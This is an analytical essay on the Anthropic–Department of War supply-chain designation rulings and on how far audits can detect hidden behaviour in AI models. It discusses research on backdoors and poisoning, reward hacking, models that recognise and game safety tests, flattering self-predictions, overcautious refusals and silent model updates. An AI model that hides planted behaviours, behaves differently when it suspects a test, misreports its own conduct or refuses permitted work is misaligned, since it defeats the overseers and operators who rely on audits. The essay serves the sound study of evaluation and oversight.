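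Two of the accusations look weaker in detail. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The department could reasonably dislike that arrangement, but it applied to exceptions to two prohibitions, not to operations in general. The questioning was a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

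### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic answered the technical claims with sworn declarations that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over. The weights stay fixed, and the department decides whether to deploy any replacement.

Before each deployment, the department and outside cloud providers test the new model. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The company added that the two red lines existed only in the contract.

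This answer refuted the claim about interference during an operation. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. By the time of the California judgment, the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by secretly training harmful behaviour into it. The government told the court that access after deployment was not its "true concern".

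The answer to that revised claim is less complete. A model that doesn't change is easier to test, but any backdoor in its weights also stays there. The department tests the model on realistic tasks, which is a sensible way to find ordinary failures, but a saboteur would choose a trigger that those tasks were unlikely to include. Anthropic showed that the department had a chance to catch a planted behaviour before deployment, but not how good that chance was.

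The contractual point is also limited, because an operator can break its contract by sending a request that Claude would answer. A policy that forbids such requests is a problem for an operator that wants to keep both its supplier and its freedom of action, even if the weights contain no restriction.

### The two rulings

Anthropic brought two cases because the department had used two statutes. It won in California on 27 August and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 25 September.

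| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
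| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |

#### California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read § 3252 as covering covert acts such as hacking, not open disagreements over contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In Lin's view, this left "trust" as the only factor that set Anthropic apart, and the department's distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism. Many defence suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, but she found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would.

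She also found that the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive areas.

A defender of the department could reply that a government may badly need a technology and still distrust the company that makes it. That would explain the interest in Mythos, but it explains the email less well, because a new contract would not have stopped a saboteur. The government itself said in its filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the department's contractual rights. Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have removed the stated risk by accepting the department's terms.

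She relied on the parties' filings to decide the question of testing. The government offered no evidence that the department's tests would miss a planted vulnerability, and it did not claim that its audit of existing Anthropic technology had found tampering. That was enough to decide the case, but it doesn't show that the tests work. The government could have cited research on hidden behaviours, such as the experiments in which Kane and colleagues' black-box attacks failed to find them.

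Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She left the department free to choose another AI supplier by ordinary means.

#### Washington, D.C.

The appeals court had been more cautious about intervening from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war.

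Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that prevented it from performing certain tasks, and that this counted as "manipulat[ing]" the product. It rejected Anthropic's argument that "sabotage" and "maliciously" imply a bad motive throughout the definition. Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as reading "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

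The majority therefore treated training as something a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's reasons. This makes some sense for an operator, because if Claude refuses to analyse a radar image, the analyst is stuck whether Anthropic meant to obstruct the army or to protect civilians. Motive matters more for predicting how the next version will behave. A supplier that introduced a refusal by accident will probably help to remove it, while a hostile one may introduce another and hide it better.

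The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when the model had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved these issues. It found "ample support" for the department's conclusion and held that no granular inquiry was needed, so the department could exclude Claude without first working out which restrictions were in the weights.

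Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had told the lawyers that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas had pressed Anthropic's lawyer too, so the hearing was not one-sided.

#### Where the courts really disagree

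Much of the difference comes from the statutes. A judge could agree with Lin that § 3252 requires an adversary and with Katsas that § 4713 covers anyone who manipulates a product. But both courts also considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and reached opposite conclusions.

Lin and the D.C. majority also differed about procedure. Lin thought the department had misunderstood how Claude works, and that if Anthropic had received notice, it could have corrected the misunderstanding and officials might have changed their minds. The D.C. majority thought hearing from Anthropic first would have made no difference. The department's later conduct gives the majority some support. According to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026), the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, well after Anthropic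 had explained the technology in court. But officials already defending a decision against two lawsuits are less likely to change their minds than officials who have yet to decide.

The most important disagreement for an audit is about updates. Lin saw little urgency in a threat from future models because the department decides when to deploy them. The D.C. majority counted Anthropic's ability to supply those models as part of the risk. Control over deployment protects the department only if its tests would catch a hidden change, so which view is right depends on how well people can audit models.

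The government needed only one of the two designations to remain in force. Despite the California judgment, the department can still require its contractors under § 4713 to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive.

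The worry is reasonable if "manipulate" includes ordinary training. Every commercial developer shapes how its model behaves, so the majority's reading would make nearly any AI supplier eligible for exclusion. But the statute also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The protection this gives a supplier depends on how closely a court examines the secretary's findings, and in this case the majority was deferential.

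Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition. They argued that the department had made its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government asked the court to deny the petition, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

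### What an audit could have settled

The department's worries differ a good deal in how far anyone could test them.

| Worry | Evidence that would bear on it | What came out in the litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could alter or shut off Claude during an operation | An inspection of the department's systems and of who can reach them | The government dropped the claim |
| Claude could drift | A check that the weights have not changed | The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that deployed models are static |
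| The current model contains hidden biases or backdoors | Tests, fine-tuning and training records | The government did not claim to have found any |
| Anthropic could poison a future version | An audit of that version before deployment | The department controls deployment, but the courts gave this different weight |
| Anthropic won't supply Claude for two uses | The contract | Anthropic said so openly |
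| Anthropic's leaders are hostile to the department | Their words and conduct | Lin found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage; the D.C. majority did not require a bad motive |

An audit could have settled the worries about access and drift fairly quickly, since they concern how the department's own systems are set up. A conversation with Anthropic's engineers and an inspection to confirm what they said might have been enough.

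Checking the claim that Anthropic's preferences were "baked into the model" required testing Claude itself. An auditor could write 200 requests for help with software that selects and attacks targets without human approval, and a matched set for the same software with a human approving each attack. The auditor would run both sets on the department's copy of Claude Gov, which has no blocking filter, under several system prompts that explained the lawful military purpose.

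If Claude did both sets of tasks equally well, there would be no sign of a trained restriction on autonomous weapons, and the dispute on that point would have been only about the contract. If it refused the autonomous set, and only that set, under every prompt, Michael would have had good evidence for his claim. The department would then have needed a different model, because signing a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would not have changed the weights.

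Claude might also have accepted both sets of requests and done the work badly. That would have supported Amodei's stated reason for the red line, that the model wasn't reliable enough. The auditor would have to score the quality of the work as well as count refusals. Even then, passing a written test would not show that the software was safe to use in a war.

An audit could also have clarified whether the refusals the D.C. majority cited, which may have included the CDC's, came from the model's weights or from a filter on the commercial product.

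No audit could have settled the argument about the two red lines. Anthropic's leaders decided not to sell Claude for certain uses, and they could keep or drop that policy whether or not the model itself would refuse those uses. An auditor could have told the department whether its model would refuse, but not whether a private company should be able to set such terms for an army.

An audit also could not have shown what Anthropic would do the next year. Training records might show that the company had already hidden something, and a clean history would be mildly reassuring. Beyond that, the department would have to judge the company's incentives and past conduct. It had already done some of this when its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process, with the two red lines already in force.

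### What a new supplier would change

Dropping Anthropic removes the risk that Anthropic will sabotage a model, but the department still needs a replacement. A model from another commercial developer will be just as opaque, and that developer will also retrain it. The department gains only if the new supplier is more trustworthy or allows more inspection.

Hegseth preferred other vendors mainly because they had never raised the same concerns. This was a good reason in the contract dispute, since a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" gives the department the freedom it wanted. But the lack of objections is weaker evidence about the model's weights. A supplier may say nothing about autonomous weapons because it has no objection to them, because it hasn't thought about them, or because it has seen what happened to Anthropic. The department can't tell from the supplier's silence which of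 these is true.

Excluding suppliers may also make them less open. The former officials warned that companies would be reluctant to build in safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. A company that kept its safeguards might publish less about them, and the department would then have to find them by testing.

The department had options between full trust and exclusion. It could have kept a version of Claude that it had already tested, refused updates until it had examined them, and prepared another company's model as a backup. These steps would not have lifted the two contractual restrictions, but they would have reduced the risk from a poisoned update. Both statutes require the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under § 3252, Lin found only boilerplate statements to that effect and no discussion of actual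 alternatives. The D.C. Circuit accepted the corresponding finding under § 4713.

Smaller operators can limit their trust in a similar way. An ambulance service that can't afford an audit might let a model draft staff rotas, where a manager would notice a strange refusal before it did harm, but keep the model away from emergency calls, where the same refusal might lead to a death. The service would judge how much damage the model could do in each job, which is often easier than judging the supplier.

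## What an audit that finds nothing shows

In the California case, the government did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's technology had found any tampering. That should reassure the Department of War only to the extent that the audit was likely to find tampering if there was any. People who favour outside testing tend to treat a clean result as good evidence about a model, those who want access to the model's weights consider it weak evidence, and those who would rather trust or drop the supplier largely disregard it.

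A clean result here means an auditor looked for an unwanted behaviour, such as a hidden refusal or a political slant, and did not find it.

### What 300 clean tests rule out

Suppose an auditor sends a model *n* prompts and none of the answers shows the behaviour. If the behaviour really occurs at a rate *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

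p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, an auditor who finds no bad answers in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad answers is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a bank's assistant that handles 20,000 questions a day would still give 200 bad answers a day.

Rare triggers are harder to catch. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a trigger found in 1 of every 10,000 prompts. The chance that 300 random prompts include it is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while the bank would encounter it about twice a day.

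The limit of 3/n is also a best case. It assumes that the auditor draws each prompt at random from the kind that real users send. For 300 independent answers, the limit is 1%. Thirty prompts run ten times each also produce 300 answers, but if the behaviour depends on the topic, they amount to only 30 tests and the limit rises to about 10%. The formula also assumes that the judge marking the answers never misses the behaviour. With 300 independent answers, a judge that catches only half the cases doubles the limit to 2%. Even with a perfect judge, an auditor who checks those answers for twenty behaviours, and wants to be 95% sure about all of them together, can claim only that each one's rate is below about 2%.

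### Choosing prompts by hypothesis

An auditor can do much better by guessing where trouble is likely. Suppose a farm supplier's assistant refuses every question about storing ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used in explosives, and one customer question in 10,000 is about this. Three hundred random questions would probably miss the refusal. But an auditor who knows that developers train models to be careful about explosives could write 50 questions about fertiliser. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being about storing ammonium nitrate, the auditor would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of seeing the refusal at least once.

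The same model might also refuse to advise on growing poppies for seed, because it has learned to associate them with opium. Fifty questions about fertiliser would not reveal that. Hypotheses lead an auditor only to behaviours that somebody suspects, so they work worst for the unplanned side effects of training. The trigger may also have no sensible connection with the behaviour. In Google DeepMind's test, for example, animals triggered a change in a model's code indentation.

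Hand-picked prompts also give a misleading rate. If the model refuses 5 of the 50 fertiliser questions, it won't necessarily refuse a tenth of the supplier's customers. The auditor therefore needs a random sample of the operator's real requests to estimate how often customers will see a behaviour, and a separate set of hand-picked prompts to look for rare triggers. If the auditor pools the two sets and finds no refusals in 350 tests, the result doesn't support an upper limit of 3/350 on any refusal rate.

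### Asking the model

Auditors could avoid a lot of testing if they could ask a model what it has learned to avoid. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tried this on a harmless example, training a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training never stated the ban. One version was trained on recipes in which a program had replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute. Another was trained with a reward that increased as its recipes contained fewer banned ingredients.

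Agarwal then asked each version about 100 dishes it had not seen in training. The questions covered what the model would use itself, what a professional chef would use, and which of a traditional chef's ingredients the model would avoid.

| | Before training | Trained on edited recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which the model left out all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
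| Banned ingredients it named as ones it would avoid, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which it said a chef would use at least one of them | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The trained models avoided the banned ingredients about nine times out of ten, but an auditor who asked them what they avoided would have learned almost nothing. Adding 20 examples in which the model stated the ban did not improve the models' lists of what they avoided.

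The fall from 0.48 is hard to interpret because the original model had no ban to report. Its score only reflects how often it happened to name one of the five. Agarwal's explanation is that training taught the models to suppress the words themselves, which would make it hard for them to list those words as things they avoid. The last row supports this, because the trained models also stopped mentioning garlic and butter when the question was about somebody else's cooking.

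Looking inside the model helped only slightly. Agarwal trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations before the model starts writing, to predict which of the five ingredients the model would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a prediction based only on how often the model omits each ingredient, so the activations added 6.4 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from recognising the dish, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe seldom contains soy sauce even when no one has banned it.

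The model's own answers did better than the probe on a simpler question. When Agarwal asked the model what it would personally use in a dish, its reply correctly predicted 87.8% of what it then included or left out. This is less evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem, because listing the ingredients is most of the work of writing the recipe. The question is another test of behaviour, and an auditor would still have to notice that garlic was missing.

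#### Models that described their training

Earlier research had been more encouraging. Betley and colleagues showed in early 2025 that models could describe habits they had picked up in training without being trained to do so, according to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Bozoukov and colleagues studied the same habits, which included preferring risky bets and writing insecure code. With a very small change to the weights, 100% of one model's answers about its attitude to risk matched its training, and 85% of another model's answers about its code did.

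The difference from Agarwal's result may come partly from the questions. Bozoukov and colleagues asked, for example, whether the model wrote secure or insecure code and told it to reply in one word. An auditor can ask that only after starting to suspect the code. Agarwal's models had to produce the list of ingredients unaided, which is closer to what an auditor with no suspicions would need. They had also learned to leave something out, as refusal training often teaches, whereas the models trained to take risks or write insecure code had learned to do something.

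A model's accurate answer about itself on one subject may not be a reason to believe its answer on another. Bozoukov and colleagues compared the internal changes behind a model's descriptions of its risk-taking with those behind its descriptions of its code, and found almost no overlap.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a much larger test on models that nobody had given a special habit. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, demographic bias and lying under pressure. In one evaluation, each model predicted, for each of several academic subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when the user objected. They then measured the correlation between the predictions and what the models did, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on which situations were worse and 0 would mean none.

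The models' predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour when they had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. When the same models saw those questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Their answers therefore appear to contain some information about how AI assistants behave, but little about how the models differ from one another. The average measured behaviour of the other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. The models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, putting their own rate of harmful behaviours about 15 points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

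Training can improve self-prediction. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training helped only with the behaviour it covered and also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing its earlier behaviour. An auditor who trained a model this way would be studying a slightly different model from the one the operator uses.

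Asking the model about its faults is still worth the few minutes it takes. A denial should carry very little weight, but an admission gives the auditor something specific to test. The auditor has to test it because the steered models in AuditBench often produced false admissions.

### What the auditor had to read

AI models now do much of the testing in audits. In the tool Petri, an auditor model invents a situation for the model under test, including the user's messages and the replies of any software the tested model calls. A third model reads the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.

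In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) examined how much an auditor's results depend on the material it is given. One behaviour they looked for was *reward hacking*, which here meant using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible programming task. Some auditors got no extra material. Others got a real codebase, which earlier research had found makes the invented situations more realistic. A third group got transcripts of the model under test attempting a similar benchmark, together with the benchmark's abstract. The table gives the average score from about 20 audits of each kind.

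| Auditor | Model under test | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 looked almost blameless or thoroughly dishonest, depending on what its auditor had read. The choice of auditor also mattered. Given no extra material, GPT-5.6 Sol found very little reward hacking in either model, so an operator who commissioned only that audit would have received a nearly clean report.

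The transcripts mattered less than the abstract. Scores rose almost as much when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, presumably because the auditor could learn from it what kind of cheating to look for and how to provoke it. The transcripts made no difference when the researchers used another group's instructions for finding reward hacking. For flattery and for compliance with harmful instructions, neither the abstract nor the transcripts had a consistent effect.

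Slater and colleagues can't say why the codebase lowered the scores, and the two plausible explanations have opposite implications for an operator. The codebase may have confined the auditor to an ordinary programming job and made it less inventive, so that the low scores result from a weaker audit. Or the models may really cheat less in realistic situations, which would make the low scores closer to the truth.

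Some of their audits failed in ways that could be mistaken for good behaviour. In one, the auditor wrote its commands in the wrong format, so there was no audit to judge and the run received the lowest possible score. As an auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol also couldn't carry out many of the audits for harmful compliance, because its safeguards flagged the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. The researchers left its results out of that analysis. An operator who saw only an average score couldn't tell that some of the tests never took place.

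### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three also assumes that a model treats a test prompt as it would a real one, but developers now report that their models often recognise tests. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that the model doesn't always state this awareness, so an auditor who only reads its written reasoning will undercount it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

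Anthropic uses tools that read a model's activations to count the cases where it treats an audit as a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge model concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the choices, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because an operator who knows only the 43% figure can't tell whether the model will refuse more or less often in real use than it did in the audit.

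Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The rate dropped to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

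Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones.

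The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. A model respected warnings 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting them, but only 23% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, perhaps because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers could match test cases to real ones only roughly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

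An audit of refusals could go wrong in either direction. A model might mistake an epidemiologist's question for a safety test and refuse it, though it would answer the same question in a working laboratory. The auditor would then report a constraint that real users never encounter. Or the model might suspect a test for needless refusals and answer more freely than usual, so the audit would find none. Sending more prompts doesn't solve this. If a model can tell tests from real use, 30,000 tests without a needless refusal put an upper limit only on how often it refuses needlessly in tests.

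An auditor with access to the activations can try to suppress the model's awareness of the test and see what changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, and thezvi quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, while most other results hardly changed. Anthropic suggests that the model may refuse less in real use than its audits indicate. But the model may also rely on suspicion to recognise misuse in real use as well as in tests, in which case suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is.

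Developers are working on the obvious remedy, which is to make tests more realistic. But OpenAI warns that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can even recognise a replay of real conversations as a test if the simulated tool replies contain inconsistencies. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic bases some tests on transcripts of its own staff's work, but thinks models may still recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

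### Behaviour that no test can find

A developer that wanted to hide something would have further advantages over an auditor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a *classifier* (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a behaviour that no efficient test of its outputs will reveal. They also proved that, for some simple kinds of model, no efficient test will reveal it even with the weights and the training data. Both results assume that certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

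A bank, for example, might pay an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications without learning how it treats a few very unusual ones.

The theorem shows what is possible, but it isn't evidence that any developer has done it. The stronger half, where the auditor has the weights, covers models far simpler than Claude or GPT. Most operators will probably encounter accidental refusals, and the theorem doesn't apply to those because nobody has tried to hide them. But it does mean that an audit that finds nothing could never fully answer the government's fear that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude.

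*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since narrowed the problem. It shows that a behaviour planted only through the labels on training examples can't have the protection that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. A defender who has the weights, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can work out what triggers the behaviour. This is more useful after an incident than before one, because an auditor who has found nothing has no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko accepts that access to the weights doesn't provide them.

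Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of searching the finished model. In principle, a developer could prove to a customer that it had followed an agreed procedure, including in its use of random numbers. This would cost considerably more than training alone. It also works best when the customer specifies the procedure and only rents computing power. The customers of OpenAI and Anthropic also buy the developer's expertise, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future research.

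### What would make a clean result more convincing

How far a clean result should change an operator's mind depends on what the operator believed beforehand and how good the audit was. Let *h* be the operator's estimate, before the audit, of the chance that the model has a particular hidden behaviour. Let *d* be the chance that the audit would find the behaviour if it existed. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance that the behaviour is there despite a clean result is

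h(1 − d) ÷ [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)].

If an operator believes there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit with a 60% chance of detecting it finds nothing, the operator's estimate should fall to about 4%. If the audit instead consists of 300 random prompts and the trigger appears in 1 prompt out of 10,000, the chance of detection is only 3%, and the estimate should fall only to 9.7%. An operator who starts at 50% should still estimate a 29% chance after the first audit finds nothing.

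Two operators can therefore accept the same clean audit and reasonably disagree about whether to use the model, because their starting estimates depend largely on what they think of the supplier. An audit can't replace trust, as people who would trust or drop a supplier point out, but it is still useful, because a good audit should considerably change even a suspicious operator's estimate.

An auditor who reports a clean result should therefore give evidence about d. The best way to get it would be to slip in a few models with known planted behaviours and count how many the auditor finds. Without that, the operator can at least ask how the auditor chose the prompts, who marked the answers, how often the marker missed things, and how many runs failed. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on one. Their results suggest varying the auditor's brief too.

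A second audit helps most if it would fail for different reasons than the first. If two audits each miss 40% of hidden behaviours and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. When both find nothing, the operator's estimate that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to just under 2%. But if both fail because the model recognises tests, the second adds very little. Searching the training data usefully complements prompting because it doesn't involve running the model, so there is no test for the model to recognise. OpenAI combines fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for failures, and argues that together they give stronger evidence than any one alone.

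Real use is the one setting where the operator needn't worry that the model is behaving differently for a test. The operator can log the model's answers and have people mark a random sample of 30,000. If all are clean and the markers are reliable, the rate of bad answers on that kind of work is probably below 1 in 10,000. But customers will meet any bad behaviour before the operator does. The ambulance service could limit the harm by using the model for staff rotas first, but 30,000 clean rotas wouldn't reveal a refusal that only an emergency call triggers.

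## Whether the audited model is the one the operator gets

An audit describes a model's weights and surrounding software as they were when the auditor tested them. The operator's customers use the *served model*, the model and surrounding software that answer requests on a given day. If the served model differs from what the auditor tested, even an accurate audit may be of little use to the operator.

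### What can change under the same name

A developer can replace a model's weights without changing the name that an operator's software calls. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one such name, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Deepseek-chat is an *alias*, a name that points to whichever version the developer currently recommends, whereas a *snapshot* is a particular version that the developer promises to keep fixed. An operator who audited deepseek-chat at the start of that period and never changed its own code would have ended up using a model it had not audited.

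The software around the weights can change too, as when a developer edits its hidden prompt or adds a filter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new safeguards that were invisible to users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) records that the company had "un-silenced" them by 11 June. A developer or host may also send a request to a model other than the one the operator named. Groq, a hosting company, automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. None of the developers and hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied reveals in its responses how it routed a request.

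Changing host can also change the model's behaviour. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface does not have. Hosts may also save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision (*quantisation*). Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model.

### Grok and GPT-4o

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. Neumann and colleagues recount that xAI found an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which holds xAI's own instructions and is separate from the model's weights, and reversed it. Users noticed the problem because the answers were so strange, but they learned the cause from xAI. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change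 My View*, cite press reports that blamed an employee, and note that xAI never published the altered prompt.

A few weeks earlier, a training update changed GPT-4o's weights and made the model too flattering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports that users again noticed first and that OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. OpenAI also changed the system prompt in response to the complaints, so the weights and the prompt changed in quick succession.

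An auditor's finding that Grok's weights contained a certain refusal would have remained true after the prompt changed, although Grok's answers might have been different. The same finding about GPT-4o would have needed rechecking, because OpenAI had retrained the model. Users couldn't tell from the answers which kind of change had happened.

Both changes were also unusually easy to notice. If a new filter had made a model refuse questions about one blood-pressure drug, newspapers probably wouldn't have reported it. News about a chatbot also may not apply to an operator's service, because the two can have different versions, prompts and filters. Seven of the developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offer both a chatbot and an interface for operators, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses.

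### The missing chain of custody

An operator who wants to rely on a published safety evaluation has to connect it to the model being served. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined whether public documentation makes this possible. It set three requirements for what it calls a chain of custody:

- a version identifier for the model that the developer evaluated;
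- an identifier, visible through the interface, for the version that is answering;
- a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or narrows the developer's earlier safety claims.

The researchers reviewed documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies, and none met all three requirements.

The researchers also ran four small probes of deployed models. One looked at answers that steered the user away from a risky request without refusing it, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Another compared endpoints (the addresses to which an operator sends requests) that all served DeepSeek V3. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated fixed prompts for 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. The probes showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. The researchers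 couldn't attribute the variation to a particular cause, because no public information linked the services to an evaluated version of the model. Some of it could occur without any change to the model, since the same weights can behave differently in Chinese and English.

Abraham and Bucknall studied nine developers and found the same gap. The table shows how many of them provide each kind of information.

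| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| A version or date in model names | 9 |
| Figures from safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to check that the served model is the one tested | 0 |

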